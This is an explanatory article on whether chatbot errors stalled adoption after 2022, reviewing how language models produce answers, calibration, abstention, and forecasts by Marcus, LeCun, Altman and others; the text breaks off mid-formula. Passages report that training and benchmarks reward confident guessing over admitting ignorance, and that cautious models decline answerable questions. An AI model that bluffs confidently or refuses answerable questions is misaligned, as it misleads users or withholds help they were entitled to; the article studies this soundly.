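# Did unreliability stall the adoption of chatbots, as some predicted in 2022 and 2023?

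## Chatbot errors and the reasoning behind the forecasts

A chatbot is a computer program that answers in conversation. The chatbots that became popular after 2022 run on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and then adjusted to follow instructions. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. More than a million people tried it within a few days, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. ChatGPT wrote fluently on almost any subject, but it stated falsehoods as confidently as facts. Over the following year, several researchers and commentators argued that this fault would confine chatbots to a few uses and that the boom around them would fade. Whether they were right depends partly on how often chatbots err, whether people notice the errors, and what they do about them.

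### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*:

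$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and each factor is the model's probability for one token, given the question and the tokens already written. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

This procedure produces a date of birth the same way as a line of verse, without looking anything up, so a wrong date can be as easy to produce as the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn.

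A language model that has only been trained on large amounts of text, known as a base model, does not yet work well as a chatbot. It continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question on a web page may well be another question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to answer instead. The company hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores.

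Contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, the share of answers with made-up material fell from 41% to 21%. OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT in much the same way, using whole conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts.

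But a reward model learns what raters like, and raters cannot always tell whether an answer is true. OpenAI conceded in its launch announcement for ChatGPT that this stage of training had "no source of truth", and that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters also often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. So the training that made ChatGPT pleasant to use, and in some tasks more truthful, could also reward it for sounding sure.

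### Hallucination, overconfidence, calibration and abstention

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Fortune (2023) reported that Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of Google's search engine, described the result as a "convincing but completely fictitious answer". When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title, and one said the degree was from Harvard instead of Carnegie Mellon. Many researchers also count answers that contradict the user's prompt, such as a miscount of the letters in a word the user typed. Fiction written on request and wrong guesses that the model labels as guesses are not hallucinations.

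The label matters because readers adjust their trust to how sure an answer sounds. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three signals of a model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to tokens, the confidence it states ("I am 80% sure"), and behavior such as hedging or refusing. Chatbot users normally see only the last two.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, labels every answer "90% sure", and gets 60 right. A reader who believed that figure would expect about 10 mistakes but get 40, so the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

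A model that attaches 90% confidence to each of 100 answers but gets only 60 right could become calibrated by getting 90 right. It could also become calibrated by lowering its confidence to 60%, but it would still get 40 wrong, because calibration is separate from accuracy. A uniform 60% would not show the reader which 40 answers to distrust either; for that, the confidence has to vary between answers. A standard measure, the Brier score, captures this difference. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model would score 0.33 with 90% confidence in every answer and 0.24 with 60%. With 90% confidence in the 60 right answers and 10% in the other 40, it would score 0.01. It would be far more useful with the same number of right answers, because the reader could tell which ones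 to distrust.

Real models of the period had gaps between confidence and accuracy as wide as the one in the example. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), researchers tested two OpenAI models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-3.5, the generation of model behind the first ChatGPT, gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right only 55% of the time. Its successor, GPT-4, was right 93% of the time at the same level. These are token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, which ordinary users didn't see, so they are indirect evidence of how confident ChatGPT's prose sounded. GPT-4's favorable result also needs a qualification, because OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a set of exam questions, and that the later training, which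 made it a better assistant, significantly worsened the match.

Buyers have little public data for comparing the calibration of current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any.

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". It adds a third outcome to right and wrong. If the model in the example abstained on 30 of the 40 questions it would have missed, it would still have 60 right answers but only 10 wrong ones, and a reader could trust six answers in seven. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real case from a test of short factual questions:

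| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. However, OpenAI noted at ChatGPT's launch that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. A chatbot that often says "I don't know" may frustrate its users more than one that is sometimes wrong.

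### ChatGPT from its launch to the end of 2023

When the forecasters were writing, ChatGPT was free, fluent and often wrong, and by default it showed no sources. On an early help page, *What is ChatGPT?*, OpenAI warned that the program had no internet connection, had little information about events after 2021 and would "occasionally make up facts", and it recommended that users check the answers. Within weeks of the launch, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned contributions from ChatGPT because "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low", according to a statement from the site quoted in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor on the company's own tests of factual accuracy,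 though OpenAI still called it "not fully reliable". Paying subscribers got web browsing in May, but OpenAI soon withdrew it and did not restore it until September 27, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing returns after being disabled 3 months ago*. Browsing supplied links to sources, but subscribers had to select it from a menu, and Lazzaro (2023), in *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose—again*, warned that they would still need to check every fact and source. OpenAI did not open its later search feature, which also supplied links, to everyone who logged in until December 2024, according to *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024). For most of 2023, then, a typical user who doubted an answer had to look it up separately in a search engine.

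### Four links from errors to failure

To stall, in the sense used here, is to stop growing or to stay within a few niches because of errors. The forecasts of 2022 and 2023 differ in their wording and boldness, but together they imply a chain of causes with four links:

1. Chatbots will go on making errors.
2. Users will notice the errors.
3. Users and buyers will leave, or will stay away to begin with.
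4. Suppliers will have to fix the fault or fail.

A forecast of stalled adoption depends on the first three. The last is reputational discipline, the pressure on a supplier to improve quality because known failures drive away future customers.

Much of this reasoning appears in *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, an August 2023 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus saw no reason to expect a cure for hallucination soon, thought that many paying customers might "lose heart quickly", and concluded that revenue might never justify the valuations of AI companies. He made exceptions for programmers, who are trained to catch and fix a model's mistakes, and for marketers who need a lot of copy but don't need it to be good. These exceptions imply that errors drive customers away only where mistakes matter and are hard to catch.

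Experts disagreed about whether chatbot errors would persist. The linguist Emily Bender told the Associated Press "This isn't fixable", while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the problem to be in a "much, much better place" within about two years, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Bender allowed that developers might tune models to be right more often, and Altman did not promise perfection. The reasoning behind the forecasts requires errors to be common enough to affect people's decisions about whether to use a chatbot when they make them, but not to last forever.

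Noticing a chatbot's errors is harder than it looks. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Participants in the accompanying user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time, and 35% of the time they preferred ChatGPT's answer, which they found comprehensive and well phrased. Programmers can often test an answer by running it, so the rate of missed errors could well be higher in medicine or history. Bender added that improvement might not help, because as models get better, the remaining errors will probably concern obscure matters, where readers are least able to spot them. If so, people may notice a smaller share of errors as the error rate falls. People can also learn of errors second hand, for example from a news story about a judge rebuking a lawyer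 for relying on ChatGPT, and distrust a product that has never visibly failed them.

People who notice a chatbot's errors may still keep using it, because many requests have no single right answer. Ouyang and colleagues sorted customer prompts to a language model by type and found that 46% asked for the generation of text, while only about 15% were questions to answer. Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketing firms, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave customers ideas. At the same error rate, a business may avoid chatbots without ever having encountered an error, because it would be held responsible for one.

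Orlick also expected companies like Google, whose search engine has a reputation for accuracy to protect, to put great effort into fixing chatbot errors: "I think they have to fix this problem." If he was right, the threat of losing customers can prevent the loss itself, because suppliers that foresee it fix the errors early and few people leave. Growth in chatbot use is therefore compatible with suppliers improving their products for fear of losing customers, but also with customers putting up with the errors and suppliers having little to fear. Telling these explanations apart requires error rates over the same years and some evidence of why suppliers made the changes they did.

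## What was predicted in 2022 and 2023

The people who predicted that chatbots would disappoint gave different reasons, and one of them treated hallucination as a side issue. One forecaster named a revenue projection as the test, another set a horizon of five years, and the rest mostly wrote "could" or "may" without a date. Those who expected the errors to go away were rarely more precise.

### GPT-4 and OpenAI's revenue projection

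In late 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) predicted in *gpt-4 prediction* that the model "won't be very useful, and won't see much practical use". nostalgebraist saw little point in guessing GPT-4's specific abilities, as others were doing, because a correct guess about any one of them would be mostly luck. GPT-3 had learned to translate well at a smaller scale than it needed to learn simple arithmetic, and even ChatGPT could not read Morse code.

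Some companies already paid for GPT-3, mostly to write marketing copy and text aimed at search engines, and in some cases to help with code. nostalgebraist expected businesses to use GPT-4 for roughly the same kinds and amount of work for at least a year after its commercial release. The prediction would fail if businesses were getting something fundamentally new, such as publishable novels or all the work of a junior software developer, and several industries were changing as a result.

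The main reason was that people didn't know how to use the models. nostalgebraist compared OpenAI to a company that discovers nuclear fission and sells it through a panel with thousands of mysterious knobs, where every setting specifies a different reactor. Fission is valuable, but a used-car dealer could do little with such a panel. Training on human ratings hid the difficulty without removing it, because it produced a character called "Assistant" that sounded like a finished product. An ordinary employee would try it, find that it didn't work in any familiar sense, and use something else.

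Unreliability is part of this argument, since nostalgebraist thought the models were dependably good at "very few things". But nostalgebraist attributed this "not so much (or not only)" to the models' limitations as to people not yet knowing how to use them. If the forecast failed, that alone would be weak evidence about whether errors drive users away, because people might have learned to use the models faster than nostalgebraist expected, despite the errors.

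In a note added to the post, nostalgebraist wrote that either OpenAI's revenue projection or the prediction would come true, "but not both". The Reuters article *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022) had reported on December 15 that OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion by 2024. OpenAI's 2022 revenue was $28 million, according to a report by The Information cited by Fortune (2023), so the projection required revenue to grow about sevenfold in one year and fivefold in the next.

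Few other forecasts of the period came with a test this clear, though the test doesn't quite match the prediction. Growth on that scale would refute "roughly the same amounts" but not "roughly the same kind", because the company could also reach the projected revenue by selling 36 times as much marketing copy. The projection also covered the whole company, including its image generator and anything it might charge the public for ChatGPT, while the prediction was about businesses buying GPT-4. nostalgebraist would also concede if price turned out to be the only thing holding back transformative uses, but nobody can determine that without guessing what would have happened at a lower price.

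More exact forecasts could be hard to score. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* is by a forecaster who tried in February 2023 to predict the model's properties from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. After OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, the forecaster could score only some of the predictions because the company had published so little about how it trained the model. nostalgebraist's year, counted from GPT-4's release, ended in March 2024.

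### LeCun's five years

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a talk at Northeastern University in May 2023. According to *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern*, a set of notes on the event, he said that in five years "no one in their right mind" would use autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time. All the well-known chatbots of the time worked this way. LeCun argued that errors build up as these models write and that the design could not be made factual.

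This forecast is about a technology, and it could come true even if chatbots flourished. LeCun expected better systems to replace the current ones, so a chatbot with a new design and a billion users would support his forecast. In the same talk, he said that existing models were useful for first drafts and code, and that software engineering would be revolutionized. According to the notes, adding a planner on top of the language model or having the model reason in steps could solve the problem. If so, it's unclear whether a language model that reasons at length before answering is the technology LeCun expected people to abandon or the one he expected to replace it.

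Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?* quoted LeCun as saying that trying to produce a good model by curating data was "doomed to failure in the long-run". He argued that a few thousand paid raters could never cover all of human knowledge. Usama Fayyad, who interviewed him on stage, thought that researchers might find the tools boring in five years, but that the tools would still have a significant economic effect by making office workers more productive.

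In January 2025, when his original five-year prediction still had more than three years to run, LeCun made a new five-year prediction. He told an audience in Davos that the current paradigm had "probably three to five years" left and that within five years nobody in their right mind would use large language models, according to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. He then qualified this, saying the models would not be the "central component" of an AI system. He also called the AI of the time "very useful".

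By 2026 LeCun was talking less about whether people would use language models and more about what the models could not do. In January, having left Meta to found AMI Labs, he said that language models had succeeded "because language is easy" but that they "don't really deal with the real world" (Fortune, 2026). In an April interview published by Brown University (2026), he mentioned five years again, but now as the soonest that researchers might be convinced they were on "a good path towards human intelligence". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he told a conference in Paris that the models were useful but would not lead to real intelligence. *LeCun at RAISE* (French Tech Journal, 2026) quotes him calling them "completely useless, essentially" for data such as video and readings from industrial sensors. All of these statements are compatible with continued growth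 in chatbot use.

It seems fairest to score the 2023 and 2025 versions as separate forecasts. The 2023 version falls due in spring 2028, and calling it wrong before then would be premature, however unlikely it looks. The 2025 version, due in January 2030, shouldn't replace it, because a five-year forecast that its author can renew every two years never falls due. The restatement was only partly a retreat, since "three to five years" from January 2025 begins before the first deadline and ends after it. But it made the claim easier to defend, because many AI products now combine a language model with search, memory and other software, and people could argue for a long time about which component is central.

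### Hallucination and the paying customer

LeCun was also one of the two main sources for *Hallucinations could blunt ChatGPT's success* (2023), an article by Craig Smith in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. It appeared on March 13, the day before GPT-4 was released, and had a slightly stronger alternative title, *ChatGPT's Hallucinations Could Keep It from Succeeding*. Smith wrote that hallucination had "hobbled" ChatGPT's usefulness. Experienced programmers still had to review the code that such models wrote, a book report might contain invented facts, and nobody could trust medical advice from a machine that made things up.

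Those points describe the present, while the forecast in Smith's headline uses the word "could" and gives no date or definition of success, so hardly any outcome would prove it wrong. The article is more useful as a record of a disagreement about whether the errors would last. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was confident that hallucination would disappear with time as models learned from human feedback to anchor their answers in reality. LeCun thought human feedback would not be enough, according to Turing Post's summary. In a comment collected by Upcarta, he later praised the article and restated the question as whether AI systems need to be "grounded in reality, not merely learn from language".

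An essay in Salon on March 19, 2023 argued that ChatGPT's unreliability created "considerable legal, financial, and reputational risk" for any business that used it for important writing. Among other evidence, it cited a report that ChatGPT had given plausible answers to tax questions on a support forum, and that tax experts had found every answer wrong. The essay was a response to Altman, who had predicted two years earlier that within five years "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice.

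The Salon writers also addressed an experiment that favored ChatGPT. Two economics graduate students at MIT had given 444 professionals short business writing tasks, and ChatGPT cut the time taken by 0.8 standard deviations and raised quality by 0.4 (a standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average). The writers replied that the tasks were boilerplate, and that two weeks later two-thirds of the participants were not using ChatGPT at work. That figure supports their case less than it seems to, because most of the non-users said ChatGPT did not know their customers or products, which is a different complaint from saying that it got things wrong. Also, a third of the participants were already using ChatGPT at work when it was only a few months old.

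According to the essay, language models would at best write rough first drafts of low-value text, which people would check for "rants and lies". It gave no deadline. Strictly speaking, it asserted a risk and left open whether businesses would avoid the models, pay people to check the output, or insure themselves. It also raised the idea of a new occupation of fact-checkers and a new type of insurance.

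Marcus came closest to predicting a stall, in the August 2023 essay that supplied much of the reasoning described earlier. He expected programmers, marketers and students to keep using chatbots, though he thought students had little money. His evidence that other customers might "lose heart quickly" was thin, as he half conceded: posts by Benedict Evans, whom he described as an influential venture capitalist; friends who had been disappointed with ChatGPT for academic research; a lawyer in trouble with a judge; and a news report that use might be falling. If Evans's experience was typical, he wrote, the field "at least at current valuations, could come to a fairly swift end".

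Marcus doubted that OpenAI could live up to a valuation of $29 billion, which The Decoder (2022) had reported in connection with a planned sale of existing shares. Based on rumor, he estimated the whole field's revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought competing startups valued in the low billions might collapse if they earned no more than that year after year.

However, a rising valuation would not be enough to refute Marcus, because he thought investors expected too much, and valuations rise in a bubble as well as in a justified boom. Revenue is a better test, especially revenue from customers other than programmers and marketers, because he had predicted that those two groups would remain customers.

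Marcus's most quotable claim is hard to test. "If hallucinations aren't fixable", he wrote, generative AI "probably isn't going to make a trillion dollars a year". The claim would be most clearly wrong if the errors proved unfixable and revenue passed a trillion dollars a year anyway. Lower revenue would fit the claim but wouldn't show that hallucinations were the reason, since a product that never made a mistake might also earn less than that. Marcus gave no date for the prediction, although elsewhere in the essay he wondered what would happen if the promise of generative AI was not borne out "in the next decade".

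### Forecasts that the errors would go away

Sutskever was confident that hallucination would disappear but gave no deadline. Altman gave one in June 2023, when he was asked at a university in Delhi about hallucinated recipes. He expected the problem to be much improved in "a year and a half, two years", or between December 2024 and June 2025. O'Brien described this as optimism, "if not an outright commitment". Altman went further in his next sentence: "But at that point we won't still talk about these." A large fall in error rates would be enough to make his first prediction true, but for the second, people would also have to stop caring about the errors that remained. They might not, because people who rely on chatbots for more important things may worry more even if there are fewer mistakes.

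Other people in the industry promised less. Bill Gates was optimistic that models could be taught "over time" to distinguish fact from fiction. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said that models were designed to predict the next word and that "there will be some rate" at which they do so inaccurately. Her statement is compatible with nearly any outcome, including the one Bender expected.

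Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, wrote on X in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz in *AI gets accurate*, a prediction for 2024 on the journalism site Nieman Lab, Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against Suleyman's claim and then told his readers to look at the fine print. Marcus said Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still makes mistakes 20% of the time. Marcus was arguing against Suleyman, so this may not be quite what Suleyman had in mind.

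Even with an agreed threshold, the two would have needed to agree on which questions to test, because a model can be wrong less than 20% of the time on ordinary requests and far more often on obscure facts. They would also have needed to agree on the deadline, since "by 2025" could mean the start of the year or the end. Marcus thought a 20% rate would not solve the problem anyway, because nobody could accept a provider of news or medical information that made things up that often.

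Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, drew a hopeful conclusion from the same dispute. He predicted that models would "begin to stop" making things up in 2024. He argued that AI companies had "every incentive to fix the problem" because they license their models to businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy information, whereas social media companies profit from misinformation that holds people's attention.

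This is a forecast of reputational discipline, and the only prediction here that depends on the fourth link in the chain working well. It had some support at the time. Dastin and colleagues had reported a year earlier that Google was keeping its chatbot technology from the general public, partly for fear of harming users and its own reputation. But Crovitz was an interested party, because NewsGuard sold its ratings to Microsoft for use in a chatbot and stood to gain if other suppliers paid for accuracy.

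NewsGuard's staff also prompted ChatGPT and Google's Bard with known false stories from its database, and the chatbots spread the falsehoods between 80% and 98% of the time. The test makes progress easy to track, but it measures only whether a chatbot repeats other people's falsehoods when prompted with them. A model could improve a great deal on it and still invent book titles. Lower rates would not confirm Crovitz's explanation either, since suppliers might have improved their chatbots for other reasons.

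On Manifold, people bet play money on questions, and the price of a "yes" serves as a probability. One user asked whether Bender's remark that hallucination "isn't fixable" would hold up. The price in *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* was once about 33% and later fell to 8%. The follow-up, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, has stood at 45%.

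The bettors spent much of their time arguing about the word "fixed". The market's creator suggested that a reputable report of a 95% reduction in hallucinations would be enough for a "yes", but also said the answer would be "no" if copying somebody else's prompt could still produce a hallucination. A model could easily meet both conditions. One bettor argued that a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, wrong 0.1% of the time and otherwise admits that it doesn't know is more useful than one that is right 99% of the time and wrong 1%. Another replied that 80% was too low, because such a chatbot would only answer trivial questions. The prices therefore reflect guesses about how the creator would rule as well as about the technology. For the 2028 market, the creator has specified that the whole product counts, including web search and citations.

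### Unused, or widely used and harmful

In December 2022, Marcus wrote in Scientific American that language models were unreliable, "here to stay" and "almost certain to flood society with a tidal wave of misinformation". Eight months later, he raised a nearly opposite possibility, that generative AI would be a dud.

Marcus argued that language models made misinformation cheaper to produce. By his account, Russian troll farms had spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election, while anyone could now have a custom-trained language model for less than $500,000. Propagandists who want to create confusion don't need accuracy, so for them hallucination was "not an obstacle, but a virtue". Scammers could fill fake medical sites with text and sell advertising on them. Marcus called for social media companies to remove misleading machine-written content, and for countries to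 consider treating mass misinformation somewhat like libel.

Sceptics thus made two predictions, which people easily confuse. One was that people wouldn't use chatbots much because they are unreliable. The other was that people would use them widely despite their unreliability, and that this would do harm. If hundreds of millions of people take up a chatbot that often errs, that counts against the first prediction, but it supports the second and makes the warning about harm more pressing.

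Marcus could hold both views without contradicting himself because they concern different users. Customers who need correct answers might leave, while spammers, who don't need them, would stay. The Salon writers also combined the two views. They expected chatbots to be of little use for serious work, but they suspected that where people did use them, the checking would "often be cursory", which would let errors do damage. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who often criticize exaggerated claims about AI, argued in December 2022 that ChatGPT was useful despite its errors, so growth in use doesn't contradict their argument. Counting every critic of hallucination from those months as having predicted failure would greatly overstate the number of failed predictions.

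### Choosing and scoring the forecasts

nostalgebraist's objection to guessing what GPT-4 could do applies to looking back as well. If enough people guess, someone will "guess lucky" and get credit for deep insight. Suppose 32 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. On average, one of them will get all five right, and that is the person whom others will quote.

People remember failed predictions selectively too. They keep repeating a striking sentence such as LeCun's long after forgetting that he recommended the same models for writing code. Once a technology succeeds, its supporters have a reason to collect the boldest predictions of its failure, and milder critics are forgotten. If chatbots had collapsed in 2024, Suleyman's "largely eliminated" might now be the famous quotation. The forecasts discussed here come from people prominent or quotable enough to be remembered,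 so the share that proves right can't show how well sceptics or optimists did in general. Later evidence may still support or undermine individual forecasts and the reasons given for them.

That requires choosing the measure for each claim before looking at the results, because the obvious measures can support different conclusions. The number of users shows whether people stay, but not whether they pay or trust the answers. Revenue can grow while customers buy the same few things, so testing a forecast that chatbots would stay within niches also requires looking at the range of uses. Error rates directly test the optimists' forecasts, but they are relevant to the sceptics' forecasts only through what users do about the errors.

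| Forecast | Claim | Due | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist, late 2022 | Businesses will use GPT-4 for about the same work, in about the same amounts, as GPT-3 | March 2024 | OpenAI's revenue against $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024; range of business uses |
| Marcus in Scientific American, December 2022 | Unreliable models are here to stay and will spread misinformation | No date | Users; amount of machine-written misinformation |
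| Smith in IEEE Spectrum, March 2023 | Hallucination could blunt ChatGPT's success | No date | Users; range of uses that need accuracy |
| Sutskever, March 2023 | Hallucination will disappear | No date | Error rates |
| Salon, March 2023 | Consequential business use is risky; rough drafts at best | No date | Range of business uses; cost of errors |
| LeCun, spring 2023 | Nobody in their right mind will use autoregressive models | Spring 2028 | Users of autoregressive models, in any product |
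| Altman, June 2023 | Hallucination will be much reduced, and people will stop talking about it | December 2024 to June 2025 | Error rates; public concern about errors |
| Suleyman, June 2023 | Hallucination will be largely eliminated | 2025 | Error rates, against 20% by Marcus's account |
| Marcus, August 2023 | Programmers and marketers will stay, others may leave, and valuations may collapse | No date ("fairly swift") | Revenue from other customers; OpenAI's valuation against $29 billion |
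| Crovitz, for 2024 | Models will begin to stop making things up, because customers insist on it | End of 2024 | Error rates, including NewsGuard's 80% to 98%; suppliers' reasons for changes |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Nobody will use language models as the central component of an AI system | January 2030 | Design of the AI systems in use |
| Manifold, first market | Hallucination will be fixed | End of 2025 | Error rates, as judged by the market's creator |
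| Manifold, second market | Hallucination will be fixed in the whole product | End of 2028 | Error rates with search and citations, as judged by the market's creator |

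## Whether the errors could be fixed

### Errors that build up with length

LeCun had a short derivation behind his claim that nobody could make these models factual. It appears on a slide in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture he gave at the University of Washington. Suppose that each token a model writes has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. Each token then stays inside with probability $1-e$. If errors strike independently and no later token can repair them, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

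$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With a 1% chance of error per token, a 100-token answer (about 75 words) would be correct 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer only 0.7% of the time. For a 500-token answer to be correct 90% of the time, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 4,700 tokens. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula follows from its assumptions, so the dispute is about those. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, rejected the assumption that every token is equally risky. Most tokens follow from grammar or from what the model has already written. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", nearly all the risk lies in the name of the city. Drawing on other researchers' measurements, they put the share of "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the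 world, at 5% to 10%. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If a 500-token answer had a 1% chance of error at each of 25 key tokens and almost none elsewhere, it would be correct about 78% of the time. With a 1% chance of error at every token, it would be correct about 0.7% of the time.

However, most of that gain comes from assuming fewer errors. A 1% chance at each of 500 tokens means five errors per answer on average, while a 1% chance at each of 25 tokens means a quarter of an error. If the same average of five errors fell entirely on the 25 key tokens, each would have a 20% chance of being wrong, and the whole answer would be correct about 0.4% of the time, slightly worse than LeCun's figure. The reply is stronger for long texts. Arbuzov and colleagues think that key tokens become rarer as a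 text grows, and that their number may even level off, because a long argument depends on a limited number of decisions. Extra length would then add little risk of error. They concede that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark, so this is a conjecture with some support from related findings.

LeCun's other assumption, that errors are permanent, looks weaker. A model can correct a wrong step a few lines later, or use a program to do a calculation exactly. Developers can also sample several solutions to a problem and take the most common answer. In one experiment that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, this raised accuracy on a set of school math problems by 17.9 percentage points without retraining. Sampling works because correct solutions agree, while mistakes in reasoning vary between attempts. It doesn't help when the model lacks the relevant fact, but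 disagreement between attempts, like the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, can at least show that its answers are guesses.

Checking each step can make a long task reliable if very few wrong steps are accepted. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a procedure in which a model works in steps, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and the model retries after a rejection. In a hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and the model gets up to 12 tries per step. If at most 0.02% of accepted steps are wrong, the model completes the task correctly more than 95% of the time, with fewer than 200 attempts on average. If 1% of accepted steps are wrong, the guarantee falls to about 37%, the same as LeCun's figure, and more retries cannot raise it. Checking is easy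 for code, which a computer can run, and much harder for a claim about an obscure person.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, July 2026), a mathematical paper, supports part of LeCun's argument. It shows that the chance of an acceptable answer falls exponentially with length if every step carries at least some minimum risk of a fatal error and later tokens never correct earlier errors. Regular checking slows the decline. LeCun's formula therefore fits a model that writes without checking reasonably well, but it fits poorly when the model checks its work or uses tools.

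Majumdar also showed that every task has a "reliability ceiling", which no model can exceed, however large:

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone sees the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The ceiling for arithmetic is 1, because the question determines the answer. For factual questions it may be lower, but search, documents or a clarifying question can raise it to 1 in principle. For creative writing it stays below 1 because readers want different things. This shortfall has little to do with hallucination, since a poem can disappoint a reader without being false. The result therefore favors the optimists on factual errors, because the missing information exists and supplying it is an engineering problem.

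That problem is larger for a general chatbot than for a specialized one. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argued that no finite set of fixes can cover everything people might ask, but that errors within a narrow use, such as reviewing one kind of contract, tend to recur. They cite a study of code in which two types of error made up 86% of failures across 14 models. They assume, but do not prove, that a narrow use can go wrong in only a limited number of ways.

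### Why models guess

LeCun's formula does little to explain errors in short answers. A birthday takes only a few tokens, so at a 1% risk per token a model should nearly always get it right, yet DeepSeek-V3 failed three times out of three. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues offered a better explanation of such failures.

Their explanation starts with the base model. A model that gave high probability only to true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, by checking the probabilities. Writing without error is therefore at least as hard as sorting, so a base model will make errors where sorting is hard. Sorting is hard for birthdays because, unlike spelling, they don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If a particular birthday rarely appears in the training data, the model can't distinguish it from the 364 wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues estimate that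 if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

A finished chatbot could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". According to the paper, it often guesses instead because the tests that developers use reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

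A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, the expected score of a guess is

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

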